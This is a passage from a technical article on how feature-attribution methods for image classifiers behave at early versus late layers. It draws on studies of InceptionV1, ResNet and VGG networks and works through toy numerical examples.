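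Saturation has the opposite effect and hides a feature that matters, like the earlier water feature with a ceiling of 1. A network can produce that ceiling through a unit that fires when water is missing:

logit = 1 − ReLU(1 − water).

If the water feature has an activation of 3, this unit is inactive and contributes exactly 0 in the penultimate layer. One layer earlier, activation times gradient also assigns the water feature 0, although removing it would activate the unit and lower the logit. The attribution in the penultimate layer is correct, but it doesn't show that the water feature keeps the unit inactive.

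The same unit shows how a sign can flip between layers. With the water at 0.4, the unit has an activation of 0.6 and contributes −0.6, while the water contributes +0.4. The two contributions differ by the constant of 1. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that a similar mechanism explains why large regions of a picture switched from positive to negative attributions between layers of ResNet-50.

These constants accumulate with distance from the output, because a layer's attributions leave out the bias terms of every later layer. Grabska-Barwińska measured the effect by comparing attributions in ordinary networks with those in versions without biases. In VGG-16, the correlation was above 0.95 in every layer. In ResNet-50, it was high only in the top two layers and fell to about 0.3 in the first convolutional layer. However, the bias-free ResNet-50 needed retraining, so some of the difference may come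 from other changes in its weights.

Features further from the output also have more routes to a class. The gradient is the sum of the contributions from all these routes, and each contribution is the product of the weights and slopes along the route. With two layers of 1,000 active units in between, there can be a million routes, many with opposite signs. If the positive routes add up to 10 and the negative ones to −9.9, the gradient is 0.1. Weakening the positive routes by 2 per cent changes the gradient to −0.1.

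Each max-pooling step adds the jumps between positions described earlier. In InceptionV1, gradients from the output pass through one of the larger pooling steps before reaching mixed4c and two before reaching mixed3b.

### Shattered gradients

With enough thresholds, the gradient can change sharply even between nearly identical inputs. For example, a layer with only two ReLUs can fold its input in half, returning 2x if x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x if x is larger. Its slope changes from 2 to −2 at x = 0.5. With each additional layer of this kind, the slope of the final output changes sign more often as x rises from 0 to 1.

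| Layers | Slope | Changes of sign between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2 | 1 |
| 5 | ±32 | 31 |
| 10 | ±1,024 | 1,023 |

The output stays between 0 and 1, but after ten layers its slope can be 1,024 at one input and −1,024 at another that differs by 0.001. Activation times gradient would then give the same feature a large positive contribution in one picture and a large negative one in the other.

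This network is deliberately extreme. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied a less regular version of the effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, mainly in untrained networks. In ordinary feedforward networks, the correlation between the gradients at nearby inputs fell exponentially with depth, until the gradients resembled white noise. It fell much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ResNet-50 has these connections, but InceptionV1 does not. Training may change the effect, so these results don't show how much the gradients resemble noise in either network after training.

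Integrated gradients are less affected by shattering because they average the slopes along a path, but the calculation must include enough points to capture the changes in slope. With several features, the result also depends on the path chosen.

### Which feature comes first

In the toy network, when a path raises windows and water one after the other instead of together, the one raised second gets all the credit. How much the order matters depends on the threshold. This table shows the effect when windows and water are both at 1 and the weight is 2. Each pair gives the contribution of windows, then of water.

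| Threshold | Score | Windows first | Water first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Without a threshold, the order makes no difference. With a threshold of 0.5, each feature contributes between 1 and 2 in any order, so both clearly support the class. With a threshold of 1.5, a feature can get all of the credit or none of it, depending on the order. Path dependence therefore varies in degree, and it matters when it is large enough to change the conclusion.

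*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that path dependence is clearly not a concern for attributions between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, it reports that, in its authors' experience, attributions between high-level features and the output are much more consistent than attributions to the input, and it concludes that path dependence is not a dominating concern for those features.

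The argument about adjacent layers holds until a ReLU acts on the weighted sum. In the toy network, a single ReLU between the windows and the score is enough to make the credit depend entirely on the order. In InceptionV1, even neighbouring blocks are not one linear step apart, since the longest route through a block has two ReLUs. The mapping is close to linear only if few of these ReLUs switch on or off along the path.

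The article bases its argument about more distant layers on experience and gives no measurements for it. An attribution can also be consistent without being faithful. The article suggests that interfaces could show how much an attribution depends on the path. One way would be to switch the features on in several random orders and report the spread of each contribution beside its average. In the last row of the table, the windows' contribution would average 0.5 and range from 0 to 1.

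### Backward rules that lose the class

Another reason some attribution methods fail further from the output is that they replace the gradient with a modified rule for passing the score backwards, usually to get cleaner heat maps. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation ignore negative inputs. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the basic rule divides the 8 in proportion to these contributions, which sum to 2. The inputs therefore get 12, 4 and −8. Under a positive-only rule, they get 6, 2 and 0.

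Repeating a positive-only rule over many layers gradually mixes the classes together. Suppose each layer has two units. At each step back, the first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit passes 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. "Fireboat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and "streetcar" starts with all of it on the second.

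| Steps back | "Fireboat" | "Streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.57 and 0.43 |

After four steps, the two explanations are the same to two decimal places. Each step reduces the difference between them to 30 per cent of what it was, because it adds positive shares of both units. Negative weights can prevent this convergence. If each unit passed on 1 to the unit directly below it and −0.5 to the other, the difference would grow by half at every step.

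Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed mathematically why long chains of positive-only steps lose class information in this way. They also found the effect in practice for most of the modified rules they tested, though not for DeepLIFT. The basic form of relevance propagation keeps its negative terms. Ancona and colleagues proved that it equals activation times gradient in a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs. Rules called "relevance propagation" can therefore behave very differently in early layers.

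In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the heat map each time. A map that stays the same can't depend on the weights that have changed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same even after the layers nearest the output had been randomized.

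This test is informative mainly when a method fails it, because even a map of pure noise would pass if it changed with the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* and noted that the test ranks methods differently from measures of fidelity.

They also showed that a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. The activations below those layers stay the same, and strongly active channels will probably still have large effects on the output. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 0.1, and each gets a random weight from the same normal distribution around zero. The first channel's contribution will be larger in magnitude in about 99 cases out of 100. A correct method would therefore pick out the same channel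 before and after randomisation, and would receive a lower score for doing so.

This criticism undermines the use of the test to rank methods, but it doesn't justify rules whose attributions barely depend on the class. Comparing the attributions for two unrelated classes can reveal this flaw without random weights. Rules with this flaw would be useless for assigning class labels to features, because each feature would have nearly the same attribution to every class, apart from differences in overall scale.

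The softened pooling rule in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also replaces the true gradient with positive shares, but only at the pooling steps. The convolutions in between keep their negative weights, so the same loss of class information doesn't follow.

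## Do experiments find that attributions improve towards the last layer?

Most experiments that compare layers find better attributions near the output, as expected from the arithmetic of the penultimate layer. Some test whether the attribution falls on the right object, and others test whether removing highly rated features lowers the class score. The best layer can depend on the measure, and several measures give late layers an advantage that has little to do with fidelity.

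### Picture grids with a known right answer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested attributions on pictures in which the location of the evidence is roughly known. Each picture is a grid of four ImageNet photographs from different classes. The network had classified each photograph on its own with at least 99 per cent confidence. In this test, called GridPG, an attribution to "fireboat" should fall in the quarter that shows the fireboat. The score is

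score = positive attribution in the right quarter / positive attribution in the whole grid.

If the fireboat's quarter gets 6 and the others get 2, 1 and 1, the score is 0.6. An attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

To test a hidden layer, Rao and colleagues treat everything before it as preprocessing, apply the attribution method only to the rest of the network, and stretch the map to the size of the picture. They did this for VGG11 and ResNet18 at the input, a middle layer and the final spatial layer, with 2,000 attributions per method. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) added five networks, including InceptionV1, and the layers in between. The trends were similar in all seven networks.

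| Method | GridPG score at the input | Change towards the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, integrated gradients | close to an even spread | steady rise, ending near Grad-CAM |
| Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM | poor | good only near the final layer |
| RISE | poor | still poor |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | high | high throughout |

Ablation-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each channel by the effect of removing it.

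### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the final spatial layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so in the usual comparison Grad-CAM has to explain only the last few steps of the network, while integrated gradients has to explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the final layer, most of the difference between them disappeared.

In the ResNets and InceptionV1, the gradient is constant at the final spatial layer. Activation times gradient and integrated gradients therefore agree there, and Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over positions has no effect. All three methods produce the same map, apart from negative values, which don't affect the score.

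The VGG networks are a better test because they have layers with ReLUs after the final spatial layer, so the methods could disagree there. Their scores still correlated strongly across pictures.

Some methods still score poorly at a late layer. In networks that end with an average, the plain gradient gives every position in the final layer an equal share, so its score is always 0.25, regardless of the image.

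### Quarters that cannot affect the class

GridPG assumes that only the quarter showing the class contains evidence for it. If two quarters show different breeds of dog, the fur of one breed may raise the logit of the other. The test would then count a correct attribution as a mistake.

To avoid this, Rao and colleagues devised a stricter test called DiFull. They run each quarter through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own class outputs, so the other three quarters cannot affect those outputs. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite quarters. If both show dogs, a method that highlights dog features whether or not the network used them will mark both.

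Activation times gradient and integrated gradients were almost perfect on DiFull at every layer, including the input. This was nearly guaranteed, because the gradient in a disconnected quarter is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull than on GridPG at the final layer, because it applies the same averaged gradient to both dogs.

In DiPart, a milder version, each quarter has its own outputs, but units near a boundary can still respond to the neighbouring quarter. The gradient methods scored somewhat lower at layers further from the output. Neighbouring pixels do have some influence, so this drop is not an error.

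DiFull can show that a method is bad but not that it is good, because it doesn't measure where the attribution falls within the connected quarter. The DiFull results do show that early-layer gradients don't assign attribution to places with no influence, so their low GridPG scores must have another cause.

### Why early layers get lower grid scores

Rao and colleagues blame noisy gradients for the lower scores in early layers. But the score could be lower in an early layer even if every attribution were exact. A made-up example uses a grid of two photographs, a dog and a cat, and a network without thresholds, in which attributions are exact at every layer. The entries are attributions to "dog".

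| | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | fur +3, snout +2 | combined unit +5 |
| Cat photograph | fur +3, cat's face −4 | combined unit −1 |
| Score | 5 / 8 = 0.63 | 5 / 5 = 1 |

The cat's fur raises the dog logit, but the cat's face lowers it by more. At the early layer, the two effects are still separate, and the grid score counts only the positive one. By the later layer, the network has already added them together. The grid score can therefore rise because the evidence has been combined, even if the attributions are no more faithful.

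Smoothing the early map has much the same effect. Rao and colleagues blurred the input attributions with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. On VGG11 and VGG19, integrated gradients at the input then scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. In one grid, activation times gradient highlighted both a dog and a wolf before smoothing, but only the dog had a positive attribution afterwards.

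They also checked whether the two methods did well on the same pictures. This table gives the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's score at the final layer and each method's score at the input, before smoothing and with the best kernel size.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34, then 0.80 | 0.27, then 0.49 |
| VGG19 | 0.30, then 0.78 | 0.20, then 0.44 |
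| ResNet18 | 0.18, then 0.63 | 0.14, then 0.18 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16, then 0.48 | 0.10, then 0.18 |

These are correlations between scores, so they don't prove that the maps match, although the example maps that Rao and colleagues show for VGG look alike.

Smoothing barely helped activation times gradient on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel so that its typical value is near zero. Much of the information about whether a feature counts for or against a class then ends up in the biases, which activation times gradient leaves out. Adding up neighbouring attributions gives a region's net contribution only if the attributions include everything that matters. When Rao and colleagues tested VGG networks with batch normalisation, smoothing stopped helping there too. Their explanation also fits Grabska-Barwińska's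 finding that the missing bias terms are large in ResNet-50.

The blur also did better than SmoothGrad's averaging over 15 noisy copies of the picture, except for activation times gradient on ResNet18. But the best kernels in the table were 65 or 129 pixels wide, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels, and the smoothed maps were somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. They cover the whole network but lose most of the sharpness that makes the input layer attractive.

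### High scores at every layer

Relevance propagation was the only method in the comparison that scored well from the input to the final layer. Rao and colleagues traced this to how it treats negative contributions. A setting called γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0 there is no extra weight, and in the limit of infinite γ the method ignores negative contributions. It scored poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, particularly at the input, but scored well at the commonly used value of 0.25 and when it ignored negative contributions.

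Their explanation is that a positive-only rule carries the signs of the final layer's attributions back to the input unchanged. If the cat photograph has a negative attribution in the final layer, its fur will not get a positive one in an early layer. The input map then scores well because the final layer did, even though the rule ignores how positive and negative contributions cancel in the layers between.

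To show how misleading this can be, Rao and colleagues modified a DiFull network without changing its output. They added two units that both sum the activations in the disconnected quarters, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, so their effects cancel. Suppose the connected quarter supplies 4 to the next unit and the new pair supplies 100 and −100. The total is still 4, but a rule that counts only positive contributions gives 100/104, or 96 per cent, of the relevance to quarters that have no influence. In their test, nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected quarters.

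### A late layer leaves less to explain

An attribution in a late layer covers only the steps after that layer. At mixed5b in InceptionV1, it can be exact without showing how the network computed the activations there. For the "carton" class described earlier, an exact attribution to a carton-like unit in the last layer wouldn't reveal that a watermark had activated the unit.

A high score at mixed5b and a lower one at mixed4c therefore come from tasks of different difficulty, because the mixed4c attribution has to account for four more blocks. A fair comparison of the layers would add the error in explaining mixed5b from mixed4c to the error in explaining the logit from mixed5b, but the grid tests measure only the second error.

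Attributions at late layers are also spatially coarser. In the ResNets, the final layer divides the grid into 14 × 14 positions, or 7 × 7 per quarter. GridPG doesn't penalise this, because an attribution anywhere in the right quarter counts as correct. Telling whether the network used the fireboat's windows or its hull requires finer positions.

Coarseness can affect even occlusion, which measures real changes. Rao and colleagues covered patches of 16 × 16 pixels in the input but 5 × 5 positions in the hidden layers. In the final layer of a ResNet, a 5 × 5 patch is more than a third as wide as the grid, so it often covers parts of two quarters. Because of this, occlusion's DiFull scores dropped slightly in later layers.

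Rao and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer depends on what the user wants. Attributions near the input explain more of the network, and in finer detail, but they localise poorly. Attributions near the output are clearer but explain less of the network.

### Removing concepts at four depths

Fel and colleagues tested fidelity more directly than object localisation does, by removing concepts inside ResNet-50. They extracted concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation after each of four successive blocks and scored their importance with eight methods. Results on the deletion, insertion and μFidelity metrics, averaged over these methods and ten ImageNet classes, improved towards the last block.

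The theorems guarantee that four of the methods are optimal at the last block. The experiment shows that attributions at earlier blocks fall short of optimal, and that the shortfall tends to grow with distance from the output.

Deletion and insertion are not ideal for comparing layers, though, because they also depend on how concentrated the evidence is. Suppose that in each of two layers, four concepts add up to a logit of 10, every contribution is exact, and we delete the concepts from largest to smallest.

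| | Contributions | Logit after each deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 |
| Later layer | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The Deletion score is ten times better for the later layer, although both rankings are perfect. This probably happens in real networks too, since Melander and colleagues found that contributions in ResNet-50 become concentrated in fewer channels towards the output. μFidelity would be 1 for both layers in the example, so its improvement with depth is stronger evidence than Deletion's.

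The concepts themselves also changed with depth. Fel and colleagues found that concept extraction also worked best at the last block, on measures such as how well the concepts rebuild the activations. A low score in an earlier block could therefore come from poor importance estimates or from concepts that leave out more of what the network uses.

### When the best layer depends on the measure

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found no single best layer. Their main aim was to improve attributions by rewriting a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that only ever add. The windows-and-water score can be rewritten in this way:

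2 · ReLU(w + v − 1.5) = 2 · max(w + v, 1.5) − 3.

With windows and water both at 1, the right-hand side is 4 − 3 = 1, as before. Neither part contains a negative weight, so features can't cancel within either part. In a deep network, the two parts grow very large, and much of the paper is about keeping the calculation stable.

To compare their methods with existing ones, Zimmermann and Loho searched VGG16 and ResNet18 for the best layer at which to apply each method. They used 50 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects for the search and another 566 for the final test. For each method, they picked one layer based on how well the method located the object there and one based on how well it did on pixel flipping.

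Pixel flipping sets the pixels with the highest attributions to the picture's average colour, 112 at a time, and records how far the class's logit falls. A larger value means a faster fall, which is supposed to indicate a more faithful attribution. The values below cover the first 20 per cent of the pixels. The pointing game measures the share of pictures in which the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object.

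LayerCAM is the most relevant method here because it sums activation times gradient over channels, then sets negative totals to zero. These results are for ResNet18, where the first digit of a layer's number gives its stage, from 1 to 4.

| Method | Layer | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 2.0.2 | 0.865 | 1.428 |
| LayerCAM | 4.1.1 | 0.971 | 0.890 |
| Relevance propagation (γ = 0.25) | first convolution | 0.852 | 1.737 |
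| Relevance propagation (γ = 0.25) | 4.1.1 | 0.965 | 0.877 |
| Guided backpropagation | first convolution | 0.867 | 1.757 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.1.2 | 0.938 | 1.307 |
| Random map | – | 0.440 | 1.067 |
| Exact outline of the object | – | 1.000 | 0.739 |

The later layer scores better than the earlier one on the pointing game for all three methods, but worse on pixel flipping. Taken at face value, these results suggest that attributions at the later layer are better at locating the object but less faithful.

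The last two rows cast doubt on that reading. On pixel flipping, the exact outline of the object scores worse than a random map, as do LayerCAM and relevance propagation in the last stage. A random map removes pixels all over the picture, which probably damages textures everywhere, while a late-layer map or an outline removes only one solid patch. Pixel flipping would then give better scores to scattered, fine-grained maps, which early layers produce, whatever the network relies on. The test also changes the pixels even when the attributions belong to a hidden layer, so it doesn't measure the effect of the hidden features themselves.

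On VGG16, the pattern is reversed for LayerCAM. Layer 2, close to the input, does better than layer 14, in the middle of the network, in the pointing game (0.855 against 0.798) but worse at pixel flipping (2.191 against 2.474). Rao and colleagues had also found LayerCAM to be an exception among Grad-CAM and its relatives, which usually locate objects better in later layers.

Splitting the network didn't stop the results from depending on the layer either. Zimmermann and Loho applied a version of LayerCAM to the split VGG16. Its pointing game score was 0.938 at layer 26 and 0.836 at layer 14, and its pixel flipping value was 1.590 at layer 26 and 2.404 at layer 14.

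The search for the best layers did not always find them. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, it selected layers 0 and 14, with pointing scores of 0.638 and 0.580. Grad-CAM++, a closely related method, scored 0.827 at layer 30 without any search. These results are good evidence that the choice of layer matters, but weaker evidence that any particular layer is best.

These findings don't contradict those of Rao and Fel and their colleagues, because the tests measure different things and a layer can do well on one and badly on another. The grid tests and the pointing game measure whether a map highlights the right place, and scores on both tend to improve as the network combines its evidence into object detectors. Fel's removals measure how much concepts inside the network affect its output, while pixel flipping measures the effect of changing the pixels in the picture that the map marks as brightest.

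Integrated gradients are complete at every layer if the path has enough points, so no layer has to be worse than another when judged by whether the attributions add up. But some layers need more points than others. With ten points, the total for windows and water came to 1.2 instead of 1, whereas the combined unit in the next layer is exact with one point. The error will therefore tend to be smaller near the output for the same amount of computing.

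### Stability

Attributions at late layers also tend to be more stable. Zimmermann and Loho measured stability with maximum sensitivity, which is how much an attribution map changes when the picture is slightly altered. They used 25 random alterations per picture.

| Method | Network | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | VGG16 | 5.508 (layer 2) | 2.656 (layer 14) |
| LayerCAM | ResNet18 | 0.913 (2.0.2) | 0.227 (4.1.1) |
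| Grad-CAM | ResNet18 | 0.738 (2.0.1) | 0.131 (4.1.2) |
| Relevance propagation (γ = 0.25) | ResNet18 | 0.521 (first convolution) | 0.200 (4.1.1) |

One would expect this if gradients become more erratic with distance from the output. Resolution may also explain part of the difference, since a coarse map stretched to the size of the picture has less detail to lose.

Another of Zimmermann and Loho's experiments shows that attributions can be stable without being faithful. SplitGrad uses the gradients of the split network, and a setting α controls how strongly it corrects for their growth from layer to layer. At α = 0 it makes no correction, and at α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original network's gradient. The results are for layer 26 of VGG16.

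| α | Maximum sensitivity | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.898 |
| 0.35 | 0.238 | 0.956 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.401 |

The most stable version was by far the worst at finding the object, and did worse than a random map, which scored 0.458. Moderate correction improved both stability and accuracy, but the map with the lowest sensitivity had lost most of its useful information.

Their version of relevance propagation for split networks has a similar weakness. It was among the most stable methods on VGG16, with a sensitivity of 0.282 at layer 26. But when Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of the network's last three layers with random ones, the ranking of pixels in the method's maps stayed almost exactly the same. Maps at earlier layers changed even less than those at layer 26. Adebayo and colleagues found the same failure in guided backpropagation.

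The attribution method can also change which network looks more stable. With integrated gradients at the input, ResNet18 had a slightly lower sensitivity than VGG16 (0.994 against 1.069), but with feature ablation, VGG16 had the lower value (0.859 against 1.077). These results aren't fully comparable, because Zimmermann and Loho used absolute values of the ablation maps for VGG16 but not for ResNet18. Still, a sensitivity value depends on both the network and the attribution method, so it can't show on its own that one network's features have steadier effects than another's.

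## What does an attribution mean in an early layer and in a late one?

An accurate attribution in an early layer such as mixed3b describes how the network used a general feature in a particular kind of picture, while one in a late layer such as mixed5b describes a feature that already corresponds closely to a class.

### From ingredients to classes

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* follows several classes through InceptionV1. For "cabbage", it picks out the activations that contribute to the class in mixed3b, mixed4c and mixed5b, which become more specific and complex from layer to layer. A leaf feature in mixed4c can therefore have a positive attribution to "cabbage" without being a cabbage detector. In a picture of another leafy vegetable, it would probably support that vegetable instead.

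In mixed4c, sand and water have separate activations, both with strong attributions to the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the two seem to fuse into a single activation. Suppose this fused activation is ReLU(sand + water − 1.5), like the combined unit for windows and water. Then a sand activation of 1 in mixed4c supports "sandbar" if there is water in the picture, but not in a picture of a desert. In mixed5b, the fused activation supports "sandbar" with the same weight in every picture. Context still matters, but its effect is already included in the value of the fused activation.

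For "fireboat", mixed4d has separate areas for windows, cranes and water, while the supporting activations in mixed5b look much more like the class itself. The windows' stronger attribution to "streetcar" makes sense because both classes have windows. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the areas they compare, so other classes may not divide into parts as clearly.

The article gives several other examples of features that become more specific.

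| Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|
| mixed4a: curved edges | mixed5b: bowls and cups |
| mixed4a: a vague "mammalian" area | mixed4b: separate areas for animals and people |
| mixed4b: text and patterns | mixed5a: menus, crossword puzzles and rulers |
| mixed4b: fabrics | later layers: specific types of clothing |

These pairings are based on how the icons look. The atlas has no way to link two layers, and similar features appear in unrelated places on the two maps. To confirm that the fused activation comes from sand and water, one could remove the sand feature in mixed4c and see whether the activation in mixed5b falls.

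### Three causes of a small average

Average attributions in early layers are very small. A feature's average can be small because its effects cancel across pictures, because its total effect is spread over many positions, or because it has little effect, so a small average alone doesn't show that an early feature is unimportant.

Early layers have more positions than late ones, so attribution is spread more thinly across them. Mixed3b has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, sixteen times as many as mixed5b, which has 7 × 7 = 49. Integrated gradients at either layer add up to the rise in the logit from the baseline. If that rise is 19.6 in both cases, the average attribution per position is 0.4 in mixed5b but only 0.025 in mixed3b. The atlas uses activation times gradient, which doesn't guarantee this total, so the factor of sixteen is only a rough guide. But the atlas records one position per picture,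 so its averages will tend to be smaller in layers with more positions.

Three made-up textures in mixed3b show how to tell the causes apart. Each has an average attribution of 0.01 per position to the same class, and all the attributions are exact.

| Texture | Attribution per position in four pictures | Coherence ratio | Positions covered in each picture | Average size of the change in the logit when the texture is removed |
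|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | 0.50, −0.50, 0.50, −0.46 | 0.02 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Spread out | 0.01 in each | 1 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Weak | 0.01 in each | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

All three would look the same in an atlas, but only the weak texture is unimportant. The coherence ratio identifies the cancelling texture. Summing the attributions over all positions separates the spread-out texture, which totals 4, from the weak one, which totals 0.1. The user can then check these attributions by ablating the whole channel, as long as they record the size of the change in each picture before averaging.

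A channel's effects at different positions in one picture can also cancel out, as they tend to in the early layers of ResNet-50. Removing the whole channel then changes little, so seeing the texture's effect requires removing the texture from only part of the picture.

### What happens when researchers remove units

Early units can matter a great deal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set single units or whole channels to zero in three networks: a small digit classifier, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In all three, this did more damage in early layers than in later ones. This may be partly because early layers often have fewer channels. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 in its first layer and 512 in its last, so one channel is eight times as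 large a share of the first layer.

The same experiments tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more. The class selectivity index is

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and r is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for "cabbage" and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Like the atlas icons, this index describes what a unit detects, and it rose with depth. But it was a poor guide to the damage from removing the unit. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship.

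These tests measured the network's overall loss, which can hide an effect on one class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy on each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on 365 types of scene, then removed a bed detector from its last convolutional layer. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". A 23-point drop on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

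For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some drop, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space. This reduced accuracy on individual classes less than removing real units did.

They then trained a simple model to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, based on what the unit detected. In tests on newly trained networks, it was right for 38 to 39 per cent of units. This is far better than chance with 365 classes, but the model still predicted the wrong class for most units, even in a fairly late layer.

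Redundancy is another reason removing a unit may have little effect, since other units can do the same job. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed larger and larger groups of units from small fully connected networks. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked units across the whole network, but when they ranked units within each layer, removing the more selective ones did more damage, at least in networks with ReLUs.

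Both results can be true because selectivity varies so much between layers. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause losses of 5 and 6, while two late units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause losses of 1 and 2. Within each layer, the more selective unit causes the larger loss, but across all four units the correlation between selectivity and loss is negative. Ranking features from different layers by their average attributions could mislead in the same way.

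The pattern within layers is less clear in larger networks. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed channels from each of the four main stages of ResNet-50, either in random order or starting with the most class-selective. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than random removal in the first three stages, but more in the last. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in late layers, but they removed one unit at a time, so redundancy could have hidden it.

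Ranadive and colleagues also suggest why early layers contain class-selective units. Selectivity rose sharply in every stage during the first few passes through the training data, then fell in all but the last stage. Early and late layers responded to pictures in unusually similar ways during those passes, which suggests that the network was still close to linear. The early selective units may therefore have given the network a crude way to identify classes, then remained after it was no longer needed. Discouraging selectivity from the start of training hurt the finished network, but starting at the fifth pass made little difference.

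Networks can classify accurately with little class selectivity. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalized class selectivity during training. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy. When they cut it almost to zero, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. So a hidden feature can be useful without being selective for any class, although this doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network are unimportant.

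The change in each logit is usually a better measure of a single feature's effect than the change in accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that removing a single parameter from a large network changed accuracy by little more than noise. Groups of units give clearer results. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected classification more than switching off random neurons.

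### When a late label misleads

In a late layer, a feature can be firmly linked to a class whose label gives the wrong idea of what the feature detects. When Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one activation on the scuba side of the map looked round, shiny and metallic, and had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They call such features multi-use, meaning they respond to very different things that look alike.

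The baseball-and-shark detector described earlier is also multi-use. It is in mixed5b, where attributions are exact, so its label "baseball" correctly names the class whose logit it raises most. But in a photograph of a shark, it may be responding to teeth.

When Carter and colleagues made the baseball in the grey whale photograph larger, the top class changed again, from "great white shark" to "baseball". Made-up logits show how one feature can produce both results. Suppose the feature has a weight of 3 for "baseball" and 1.5 for "great white shark", and the baseball patch changes nothing else.

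| Patch | Feature's activation | "Grey whale" | "Great white shark" | "Baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Small | 2 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Large | 8 | 12 | 23 | 26 |

The shark class's score starts just below the whale class's, so a small increase is enough to put it ahead. The feature raises the baseball class's score twice as much, but that score starts so far behind that it becomes the highest only when the patch is large.

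They also pasted noodles into a picture of a frying pan to make the network classify it as a wok. This lowered the original class's score less, and the attribution of the noodle activations also differed less between the two classes. So a larger difference in attribution went with a larger effect on the score, but a few hand-picked examples can't establish a general rule.

In the larger test of ten patches, the success rate rose from about 40% to about 50% when Carter and colleagues chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each picture. Some of that increase is expected, because each picture gets several attempts and only the best one counts.

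A patch can also change the result by covering evidence for the original class, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise. This controls for blocked evidence, but it doesn't show that the patch worked through the detector that inspired it. A more direct test would add the baseball while holding that detector's activation at its original value. If the class still changed, other features must have been responsible.

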